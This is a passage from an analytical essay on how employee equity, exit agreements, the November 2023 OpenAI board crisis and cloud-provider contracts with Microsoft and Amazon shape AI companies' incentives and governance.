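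None of this research carries over neatly to OpenAI or Anthropic. The companies it covers mostly had ordinary workforces whose shares were a modest addition to their pay, while many AI staff hold stock worth many years' salary. Just as important, the cautious employee-owners in Faleye and colleagues' study had wages and jobs to protect, and an AI researcher with several outside offers does not. Companies also choose whom to give equity to, so those that grant many options may already have been more willing to take risks. And "risk" in these studies usually means an uncertain financial return, so a company that releases a dangerous model with steady sales could count as low-risk.

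The evidence supports the claim that options encourage risk-taking and that unvested equity keeps people from leaving, but it does not show that broad share ownership by itself makes a workforce hostile to safety.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Equity can also give a company power over its staff. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, risked losing all their vested equity.

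This term was startling because employees normally think of vested equity as pay they have already earned. But OpenAI's staff held profit units in a private company, and their terms gave OpenAI unusual control over them. A departing employee had 60 days to sign a release of legal claims or lose the units. In a second article, Piper published company documents that also let OpenAI exclude former employees from tender offers, which could cost them nearly as much as having their units cancelled.

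An engineer who leaves with units worth $2 million and believes the company is neglecting safety can keep the money by signing the agreement and staying silent. If she refuses to sign and publishes her concerns, she could lose all of it. A colleague with no criticisms gives up nothing by signing. The agreement therefore mostly pressured the people whose warnings directors, regulators and the public most needed to hear.

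The larger an employee's stake, the more pressure the company could put on them. This is the reverse of the superstakeholder argument, in which employees have leverage over the company, but the result for the mission was much the same.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign when he left OpenAI in 2024. He expected to lose equity that made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After Piper's report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have existed and that he had not known about it. Some of the documents Piper published had Altman's signature. OpenAI then told former staff it would not cancel their vested units, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

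Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end, but he did not know he would when he refused. His refusal is better evidence of commitment to a mission than any statement a person can sign without risking anything.

### Employees who put safety first

Other staff left or spoke out at about the same time. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had come second to "shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, so leaving may not have cost him money. In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements and financial penalties to silence criticism about risks.

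Former employees' money and their stated views conflicted most clearly in April 2025, when twelve of them asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The company was planning to reduce its nonprofit's control and, reportedly, to remove the caps on investors' returns. The former employees argued that ending the nonprofit's control would violate OpenAI's mission, and that OpenAI had used that control to recruit people like them. Any of them who still held equity were opposing a change that could have made it more valuable.

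Former employees also signed *Not for Private Gain*, the open letter that Hart supported. The signatories, who Weiss notes included three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The attorneys general had more power over that decision than the former employees did, but the employees' testimony made it harder to dismiss the mission as a slogan.

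Resignations continued after OpenAI changed its structure. The researcher Zoë Hitzig left in February 2026, as OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and wrote in The New York Times that she feared the company would repeat Facebook's mistakes.

Employees paid in equity don't necessarily all favour profit. People choose employers partly for their missions, and Fore reports that Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money. Someone who joined to make AI safe may value a safety measure far more than the money it loses her on her shares.

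Still, most of the open critics had already left, and they are few compared with the thousands who stayed. Staff may also keep quiet for reasons other than money, such as agreeing with the company or thinking they can do more good inside it. Without knowing how much equity each person had, nobody can tell how often equity changed someone's mind. Resignations also weaken support for the mission inside the company, since they leave fewer staff who care enough about safety to quit over it.

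In July 2026, a much larger group of 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control AI systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) listed employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the first signatories. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, but they had asked for the means to slow it if necessary.

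Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, were among those who signed, so this was not a revolt against management. The signatories did not threaten to leave or ask their own employers to slow down alone. They wrote that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

They can hold this position and still have a strong interest in the share price. In the earlier model, an employee opposed a six-month delay because it would cost her $10 million on her shares, while the safety tests were worth only $4 million to her. Suppose that 70 per cent of her loss came from customers moving to rivals. If every company had to delay, that part of the loss would disappear, leaving her with a loss of $3 million. This is less than the tests are worth to her, so she would support an industry-wide delay even though she opposed one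 at her company alone.

The statement is therefore good evidence that many equity-paid employees worry about AI's dangers, but weak evidence that they would accept a large loss at their own company to reduce them.

### Pledges to give the money away

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged to give 80 per cent of their equity to philanthropic causes. Each held about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). At the listing price, each stake was worth $19.9 billion, so together the pledges come to about $111 billion.

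The founders' planned donations would weaken their profit motive if they cared only about money for themselves. A decision that lowered Anthropic's value by 1 per cent would cost each founder about $199 million, but only $40 million of that would come from the part they plan to keep, which hardly matters to someone who already has billions.

But people who pledge 80 per cent of a fortune presumably care about what it will do. The other $159 million would have gone to their chosen causes. If a founder values that money as much as her own, the pledge changes what she wants the money for without weakening her motive to make it.

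Planning to donate her equity could even increase an employee's appetite for risk. A second billion dollars adds little to a person's comfort, but a charity that buys malaria nets can use it nearly as well as the first. A donor may therefore care more about the average result of a gamble than about the chance of losing, much like the engineer with $5 million in the bank. She may also find it easier to justify a commercial decision when most of the proceeds will go to charity.

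Her concern for strangers should restrain her too. In the risky launch from the start of this section, the company's value rises by $2.4 billion on average. An owner with 1.3 per cent of the shares, about what each Anthropic founder has, would gain $31 million and give away $25 million of it. The launch would also do an average of $4 billion in damage to outsiders. Anyone who wanted to help people and estimated the danger correctly would consider this a terrible trade. The pledge does harm only if it makes her underestimate the damage or overestimate the good the company's success will do.

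The founders still hold nearly all of their shares. Faisal reports that they sold almost $2 billion of shares between them at the listing, less than 2 per cent of what they own. If a founder promises to give later, the money for her causes still depends on Anthropic's share price, which it would not if she transferred shares to an independent charity that sold them quickly. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund also depends on the share price, since it holds 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the listing price.

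The pledges cover the founders' money but not their votes. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that leaders of the AI boom should be willing to "give away both their wealth and their power". But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' special share, which has no claim on profits, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters that go to shareholders. Each founder can give away up to 98 per cent of their shares and still have a say in how to cast that vote.

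## How the threat of mass resignation reversed the OpenAI board's decision in November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used the power its founders had given them to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. Neither the staff nor Microsoft had a vote. The crisis is the main evidence for the superstakeholder argument, and several of the people involved gave sworn testimony about it in Musk's later lawsuit.

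### Friday and Saturday

OpenAI's board had six members. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On Friday 17 November these four dismissed Altman, removed Brockman as chairman and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They said only that Altman "was not consistently candid" with the board and gave no details (Fortune, 2023).

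The directors also had a 52-page memo that Sutskever had written at the independent directors' request. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. Sutskever described the memo in October 2025 in testimony published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her claims with the other people they concerned. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

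Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI, and its planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Even so, nobody warned its chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the board was about to act.

The venture capital firms had even less power. Mathews (2023) reported in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* that most of them had bought in through a $300 million tender offer that April, at a valuation of $29 billion. This gave them a share of any profits but no control. However, one of them, Thrive Capital, was leading a new offer to buy shares from OpenAI's employees at a valuation of $86 billion. It had not yet sent the money, so it could still withdraw, and the employees would bear the loss.

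Brockman resigned immediately, and SemiAnalysis reported that Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who had led work on GPT-4, did too. On Saturday night most of the staff, including Murati, publicly supported Altman and Brockman. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

The directors had one alternative to bringing Altman back that might have kept OpenAI under leaders they trusted. Sutskever testified that they spoke that weekend with Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy with this, but recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, though he could not identify them.

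### Microsoft's offer

Nadella and other investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman and Brockman rehired. Murati told a director on Sunday night that she planned to rehire them. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch who had long argued for caution about AI. Just before midnight, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research unit at Microsoft that their colleagues could join.

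Microsoft had prepared to take in OpenAI's employees. Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files* describes court filings in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote on Saturday that the company had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary and was ready to file them on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that taking in the team would cost about $25 billion, or more than $32 million per employee, so the estimate presumably covered compensation for lost equity as well as salaries.

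Microsoft could also withhold money it still owed OpenAI and the servers that ran OpenAI's models. Hiring the staff gave Microsoft a fallback if OpenAI failed, which made any threat from it more credible. Investors liked the plan, and Microsoft's shares closed at a record high on Monday (Beltran, 2023, *OpenAI’s investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back*). Still, the plan was an expensive second choice, because Microsoft would have had to build a research organisation and might have lost much of its investment. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Microsoft was open to Altman's return to OpenAI if the directors resigned and OpenAI changed its governance to prevent anything similar.

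Altman's move to Microsoft was the worst outcome for the venture capital firms. They might have backed a new company led by him and Brockman, but they could not invest in a department of Microsoft, and their OpenAI stakes could become worthless. Some considered suing the board, and some considered writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero, which would have made it harder for the company to raise money. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, wrote that she understood one firm had helped to draft the staff's petition. If so, investors with no power over the board were working through employees who had some. But Shontell did not name the firm or her source, and the employees had many reasons of their own to sign.

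### The letter

The time stamps in The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* show how quickly the staff reacted. The outlet reported Nadella's announcement at 12:17 on Monday morning, California time, and the employees' letter at 6:49. The signatories demanded that every director resign and that Altman and Brockman return. They said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which "has assured us there are positions for all OpenAI employees".

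The letter had more than 500 signatures by mid-morning. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 staff had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. The Verge Today reported that Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

Microsoft's offer made a joint departure practical because it covered the whole staff and came from a company that already had the necessary computers. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, also promised to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and one investor said that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff. Individual researchers could have left for these other employers, but that would have split up the team.

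The threat was probably weaker than it looked. Business Insider later interviewed current and former employees, and Best of AI's summary of its report describes the threat as largely a bluff, since most of them did not really want to work for Microsoft. *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (DailyAI, 2023) reports that employees considered Microsoft slow and bureaucratic.

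On Monday the directors were ready to test whether the staff would really leave, which would have been an enormous risk. Even if 600 of the 747 had stayed, OpenAI might have lost most of the people who knew how to train its largest models, and several of those had already resigned. Customers were also approaching other AI developers, Anthropic and Cohere, in case OpenAI stopped working properly. The threat to resign could therefore work even if most of the employees were bluffing.

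### Altman's return

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement to bring Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Altman did not immediately regain his board seat, and the new board commissioned an outside investigation.

Microsoft had a say in who might govern OpenAI next. Nadella testified that he and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors. They vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined the board, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella called this input "suggestions", but Microsoft had just offered to hire OpenAI's entire staff, so its suggestions mattered even without a formal vote.

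The staff share sale went ahead after all, in February 2024, at a reported valuation of $80 billion.

### The evidence about motives

Several of the main participants gave evidence in Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in spring 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted their advisory verdict on 18 May, and Musk announced that he would appeal. The Decoder points out that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and never reached Musk's allegations. The verdict therefore does not show whose account of November 2023 is right.

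The witnesses also had their own interests. Sutskever owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyers. But he repeated his criticisms of Altman in court, which helped Musk's side, so the money did not determine everything he said.

### How much money explains

Employees had a lot to lose. Best of AI lists typical equity packages of $2 million over four years, on top of base salaries that usually started at $300,000. Assuming that OpenAI had issued no new units, the planned sale would have priced employees' units at nearly three times the April level. Shontell considered the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. Thrive was still pursuing it, but on the assumption that he would.

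Microsoft's offer complicates this explanation. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft employees angered by plans to hire OpenAI staff* (2023) reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly promised to match OpenAI employees' pay. Suppose an engineer has vested units worth $3 million at the price of the planned sale. If she is certain that Microsoft will replace all of it, her threat to resign is credible because she would lose nothing by leaving, but she also has no financial reason to want Altman back at OpenAI. If she thinks there is only an even chance that Microsoft will pay, his return is worth $1.5 million to her on average. She then has a strong reason to sign the letter, but less reason to carry out the threat.

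Some employees doubted that Microsoft would match their pay, because its promise was only verbal and they could not see the internal estimate of $25 billion. Money is therefore probably a better explanation for why many employees wanted Altman to return than for why the board believed they would leave.

The engineer's decision to resign also depends on what she expects her colleagues to do. If most of them stay, resigning means giving up profit participation units that may still be valuable. But if she expects nearly all of them to leave, she might as well leave too, because the units will be worthless whatever she does. Depositors in a bank run reason the same way. Seeing more than 700 names on the letter could therefore have led employees to resign even if they had signed as a bluff and would have preferred to stay.

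The financial explanation fits the people at the centre of the crisis less well. An investor whom Beltran quoted said that Altman had no true equity in OpenAI but thought he might have some "shadow equity". Brockman, Pachocki and Sidor resigned before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Sutskever did have equity, yet he helped to dismiss Altman just before a planned sale at three times the April price. He later testified that he had not worried that weekend about losing his stake. That testimony is convenient for him, but his vote to dismiss Altman supports it.

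### Loyalty to Altman and anger at the board

The early resignations and public messages of support suggest that many employees were loyal to Altman. Their demand for his return also suggests loyalty, because they could have asked only for an explanation or better directors.

Yet two of the most prominent signatories, Murati and Sutskever, had supplied the case against Altman. Murati had provided most of Sutskever's screenshots, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman had at times deceived her and others. She still wanted him back because she feared that OpenAI would collapse. When Altman texted her during the crisis to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). Most of the staff, however, did not know what Murati and Sutskever had told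 the directors, and may have taken their signatures as a sign that the accusations were unfounded.

Anger at the board probably motivated the employees as much as loyalty did. In their letter, the employees accused the directors of giving too little evidence for their claim about Altman's candour and of "negotiating in bad faith", according to Hot Air (2023), which drew on CNN's copy. They also objected that the board had replaced Murati after two days. Executives and investors were no better informed. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the reasons for Altman's dismissal, and Altman told the court that the board had given him little explanation, according to Quartz (2026).

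The staff sent their ultimatum even though Shear had promised to hire an independent investigator. Some of them might have waited for the findings if they had wanted only an explanation. But the directors had already rejected Altman's return and chosen a third chief executive in three days, so the staff had little reason to trust an investigation under the same board.

The board's silence also left an employee deciding whether to sign with almost no reasons to weigh against how the dismissal would probably hurt her finances, her colleagues and her work. If the directors had published Sutskever's memo, some staff might have accepted their decision, but publication would also have exposed Murati as the main source and invited questions about claims that nobody had checked. Sutskever himself later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

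### Pressure to sign

Employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign the letter. Staff also put growing pressure on Sutskever to change sides, according to The Irish Times. An employee still undecided on Monday afternoon knew that most of the company had signed, that Altman might soon be in charge again, and that people would easily notice if her name was missing.

This can explain the last couple of hundred signatures better than the first couple of hundred. More than 500 people had signed within hours, and the earliest of them had no crowd to follow. The interviews are also weaker evidence because employees gave them after Altman had won and nobody had to move to Microsoft. People who were going to spend the next few years at OpenAI had good reason to say that they had never really wanted to leave.

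A secret ballot might well have produced a large majority for Altman too, but nobody held one.

### Whether OpenAI's collapse would have defeated its mission

During the crisis, executives and directors disagreed most sharply about what the mission required. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied with "something to the effect of" it being consistent, and that he thought she had said so even more directly.

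Toner had a point, since closing can be the best way for an organisation to serve its purpose. If the directors had believed that OpenAI under Altman was dangerous, they could not have treated its survival as an end in itself.

But Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's staff. As Tallarita's comparison with a takeover implies, if OpenAI had collapsed, its researchers would have gone on building similar models at Microsoft without a nonprofit board above them. Even a director who cared nothing for OpenAI's investors therefore had a reason to give way.

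Sutskever said that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no. CTech quotes him as testifying that he switched sides because "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." This explanation is convincing in the cases of Sutskever and Murati, because both supported Altman's return despite serious doubts about him.

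The motives of the rest of the staff are harder to judge. Employees who believed the mission depended on OpenAI's survival were threatening to cause the collapse they feared, which they could have prevented together by staying. Each might reply that one person staying would not have saved the company. Still, the belief that OpenAI had to survive matched their financial interests, so an employee could hold it sincerely without having to find out whether the mission or the money mattered more to her.

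### Without equity or without Microsoft

If OpenAI had paid its staff only in cash, they would have had no share sale to lose if Thrive withdrew its offer. Fewer people might have signed the letter, and it might have spread more slowly. But those who did sign would have been harder to ignore, because Microsoft could easily have matched a salary of $300,000, and nobody would have had to trust a verbal promise about millions of dollars in equity. The early resignations, the anger at the board and Murati's fear of a collapse would probably still have happened. Equity seems to have brought more people into the revolt and made them more determined, but it is quite possible that a smaller revolt would have been enough to reverse the board's decision.

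Removing Microsoft's offer would probably have made more difference. Altman and Brockman could still have started a company with money from the same venture capital firms and given recruits new equity. But they would have needed months to raise the money and obtain computing power, and a new company could hardly have hired 770 people at once. The directors would not have had to decide within two days, and could have explained themselves, negotiated with the most important researchers one by one and seen who actually left. They might still have lost, since Altman's supporters had begun to resign before Nadella made his announcement.

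The crisis supports the superstakeholder argument about leverage, because people and companies without votes forced out a board that had complete legal control. It offers much weaker support for the claim that they used this leverage to put profit ahead of safety, since it is unclear whether the directors were defending safety.

People who knew about the conflict told the South China Morning Post that Altman and Sutskever had clashed over how fast to develop and sell AI and how to limit its harms. In his memo, Sutskever also accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before a safety review board. He had only her word for this, and later said the episode had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". What he described in testimony was mostly about honesty and management. On the Sunday of the crisis, Scott told colleagues in an email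 that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman "over a variety of issues" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026). According to Fortune, Shear, whom the directors themselves had chosen, wrote that he would not have taken the job "without board support for commercializing our awesome models".

The law firm WilmerHale conducted an outside investigation, and OpenAI published a summary of it in March 2024. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. The summary deserves some caution because OpenAI published it after Altman's return and did not release the full report, but it is consistent with most of Sutskever's testimony.

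An employee who signed the letter was therefore not clearly choosing money over safety. She could have believed she was defending a capable chief executive against directors who would not explain themselves. A better test of equity's influence would compare the stakes of those who signed early, those who signed late and the 23 who had not signed by Monday night, but nobody has published such a comparison. If the people with the most to gain from the share sale signed first, and recent recruits with little vested equity held back, the financial explanation would be much stronger.

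## How cloud providers gain leverage through control of computing power

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's whole staff in November 2023 was credible partly because Microsoft already ran the servers they used. Altman had told Bloomberg in June 2023 that losing those servers would have left OpenAI "effectively paralyzed". Yet OpenAI had chosen Microsoft freely in 2019, when other companies also rented out computing power.

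Economists call the danger in this position hold-up: using another party's dependence, once it has committed itself, to extract better terms.

### Why bargaining power shifts after a commitment

Oliver Williamson explained in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) how a buyer with many possible suppliers can end up depending on one. Competition between suppliers protects the buyer until it signs a contract. The buyer then adapts its equipment, staff and plans to the supplier it chose, and it loses much of that investment if it leaves.

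Suppose two cloud providers each offer to run an AI developer's training for $300 million. The developer picks one and spends $50 million adapting its software to that provider's chips. When it needs a second training run, moving to the other provider would cost another $50 million in software work and $100 million in delays, so it would pay its current provider up to $450 million to stay. If the provider could rent the same chips to someone else for $300 million, both sides benefit from any price between those two figures. If they split the difference, the developer pays $375 million for the same service.

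Instead of money, the provider could ask the developer to release a new model earlier or grant exclusive rights to it. The developer would be better off agreeing to any request that costs it less than $150 million. A mission-driven developer might give up a safety measure for the same reason.

Suppliers can also become dependent on a developer. If the provider had built its data centre to the developer's design, and other customers would pay only $200 million for it, the bargaining range would run from $200 million to $450 million. An even split would give a price of $325 million.

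A long contract can fix the price in advance, but it can't cover everything. In 2019 OpenAI could not have known which chips it would want in 2025, or how many. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, 1986) and Hart and John Moore (*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, 1990) argued that the owner of an asset decides how it is used in any situation the contract doesn't cover. A developer that rents its chips has to find others after a dispute, while one that owns them keeps them.

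Their theory also predicts that people who fear hold-up will invest too little. If adapting software to a provider's chips costs $50 million and saves $80 million, it is worth doing. But if the developer expects the provider to take half the saving by raising its price, the developer would get back only $40 million, so it won't adapt the software. It may prefer software that runs less efficiently but works on any cloud.

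### Moving a training run to another cloud

A large training run can use thousands of chips for weeks or months. The developer saves copies of the model along the way, so in principle it can move the run to another provider. But that provider must have an equally large group of chips free, and the developer's software must run well on them.

How hard it is for an AI developer to switch cloud providers depends mostly on the chips it uses. CUDA, the software developers use to control Nvidia's chips, works only with Nvidia's products. But several clouds rent out Nvidia's chips, so a developer can switch providers without changing chips. Amazon and Google also design their own AI chips and offer them only through their own clouds. A developer that relies on these chips has to rewrite part of its software to switch, and may also have to pay fees to move its stored data.

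OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US competition regulator, suggests that OpenAI was still moving 17 months later. The evidence is one change to the public code of an old model, GPT-2, labelled "move to azure". The change indicates that some work was unfinished, but it is weak evidence that the whole move took 17 months.

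A shortage of chips can make switching cloud providers almost impossible at any price. In late 2023, developers reported waiting several months to rent AI chips from the major clouds. One said it was "literally not possible" to get AI servers without an existing contract or payment in advance. A developer that wanted to leave its provider after a dispute would have faced the same wait.

### What the suppliers' contracts contain

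The FTC report is the most detailed public account of these contracts. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over their agreements and internal documents. The published version has many redactions and often omits which partnership has which term. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

In all three partnerships (Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic), the developer had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Federal Trade Commission staff call this "circular spending". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that a substantial part of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was believed to be cloud credits, which OpenAI could spend only with Microsoft.

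Suppose a cloud provider invests $1 billion in an AI developer in the form of computing credits. If the computing power costs $600 million to supply, the provider gets $1 billion of shares for $600 million. If the developer leaves after using half the credits, it loses the other $500 million, so the investment makes leaving more expensive.

The provider risks less than the headline figure. One provider wrote in an internal document that if its partner defaulted, it could rent the equipment to others or use it itself. In the earlier example, this option keeps the lower end of the bargaining range at $300 million instead of $200 million.

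Several other terms give suppliers influence without a vote:

- **Consultation:** At least one provider's executives could advise the developer, and at least one provider received advance notice of important decisions.
- **Equal treatment:** At least one developer could not release a new model through its own service before it was available on its partner's cloud, or keep a much better version for itself.
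- **Technology:** Several providers could use their partner's models and research, in some cases commercially.
- **Information:** Providers saw confidential data on their partners' finances, customers and future computing needs. One called this a "multi-year crystal ball".

The equal treatment term could directly affect safety. A developer might want to try a risky model with a small group of its own customers first, but if its contract required it to launch on a much larger cloud at the same time, it would need an exception. The public text does not show whether the contract allowed exceptions.

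A supplier with the rights to carry on with its customer's technology has less to lose if the customer fails, so its threats are easier to believe. During the 2023 crisis, Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". One provider described its partnership as a bridge until its own models were competitive.

### Microsoft's rights before 2025

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the two companies confirmed the arrangement in January 2023. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, was to run all of OpenAI's research, its products and its API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their software. OpenAI could not simply rent servers from Amazon if Microsoft was slow or expensive.

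Microsoft also committed itself to OpenAI. By May 2020 it had built a supercomputer designed to train OpenAI's models and reserved for OpenAI's use. Microsoft described it as one of the five most powerful publicly known supercomputers in the world. FTC staff think other developers might find it harder to adapt their models to this machine, so Microsoft would also have lost something if OpenAI had left.

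Microsoft also had a link to OpenAI's board, although it had no seat. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on both companies' boards for over three years, until he left OpenAI's in March 2023. He owed duties to both companies, and his presence did not give Microsoft a vote, but it probably helped the two boards understand each other.

OpenAI had one unusual defence, which was that Microsoft's rights did not extend to AGI. OpenAI had promised that licences for AGI would benefit "the nonprofit and the rest of humanity", not investors. OpenAI would also decide when AGI had arrived, so its board could threaten to declare it. The threat was hard to use because AGI is so difficult to define that Microsoft would almost certainly have contested an early declaration, and OpenAI would still have needed Microsoft's servers during the dispute.

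By 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI had replaced Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power with a right of first refusal, which gave Microsoft the chance to supply any new capacity before OpenAI bought it elsewhere. This is weaker than exclusivity but still discourages competition, because a rival might spend months preparing an offer only for Microsoft to match it. If Microsoft declined to match, the rival would have reason to worry that it had offered too much.

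### What each side gave up in October 2025

By 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's servers and also its cooperation in restructuring. OpenAI wanted to exchange the capped claims on its profits for ordinary stock, as investors in its 2024 funding round had demanded. It could hardly do this without the agreement of Microsoft, which held the largest of those claims.

The companies reached a settlement, which OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October. Microsoft supported the new structure and gave up its right of first refusal. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. It also extended Microsoft's rights to its models and products until 2032, and accepted that an independent panel must verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft received stock worth about $135 billion, or roughly 27 per cent of the company.

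OpenAI gets computing power for the $250 billion it promised Microsoft, so the money was not a fee for Microsoft's consent. OpenAI would have had to buy an enormous amount of computing power from somebody anyway. But the promise takes away its freedom to buy that capacity elsewhere if a rival becomes cheaper or better, and nobody can yet say how much that freedom is worth.

The new stock was a clearer gain for Microsoft. Its share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion under the old structure. The new stock was already worth about $43 billion more than that, and ordinary stock has no cap on returns.

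The most important concession for the mission extended Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI had withheld AGI from its investors so that the technology could serve the public, and it gave up part of that protection in a deal with its main supplier and largest outside shareholder. This is better evidence for the superstakeholder argument than most of what happened in 2023, because withholding AGI was part of the mission and the companies announced the concession themselves.

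Control of computing power may not have forced the concession. Microsoft's main source of leverage in 2025 was probably that the restructuring needed its consent, which would have been true of such a large investor even if it owned no servers. OpenAI's management also wanted the restructuring for its own reasons. And the old exclusion might never have protected anyone, since OpenAI's directors would have had to declare AGI while they still needed Microsoft's help.

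Microsoft also let OpenAI sell products other than its API through any cloud, and gave up any claim to the consumer devices OpenAI was developing. In return, Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

### Amazon's investment and the April 2026 agreement

Microsoft still controlled where OpenAI could sell its API, so companies that kept their data and software on Amazon's cloud could not use OpenAI's models through it. index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity* reports that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in an April 2026 memo that the Microsoft partnership limited the company's reach among business customers. It also reports that two months earlier, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion order for Amazon's cloud services.

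On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced another agreement with Microsoft, which let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft kept its licence until 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. OpenAI's products would still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft could not provide what they needed and chose not to.

OpenAI also continued to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue, which *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports is 20 per cent. These payments now last until 2030 whether or not OpenAI reaches AGI, and their total is capped at an amount the companies did not disclose. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

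| | January 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can buy computing power | Microsoft only | Any supplier, with $250 billion more promised to Microsoft | Any supplier |
| Where OpenAI can sell its models | Azure only | API on Azure, other products on any cloud | Any cloud, but first on Azure |
| Microsoft's rights to the technology | Exclusive until AGI | Exclusive until AGI, then continuing to 2032 | Non-exclusive to 2032 |
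| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until AGI | Until a panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, with a total cap |

Bargaining theory predicts roughly this sequence. As OpenAI found other suppliers, Microsoft's control over OpenAI's purchases and sales weakened, and Microsoft took more of its return in forms that didn't depend on exclusivity, such as stock, large orders and guaranteed payments. But a simpler explanation for part of the change is that OpenAI had grown too fast for one provider to supply it easily. The Information reported in October 2024, in an article the FTC cites, that OpenAI's leaders already thought Microsoft was supplying servers too slowly.

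### Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI

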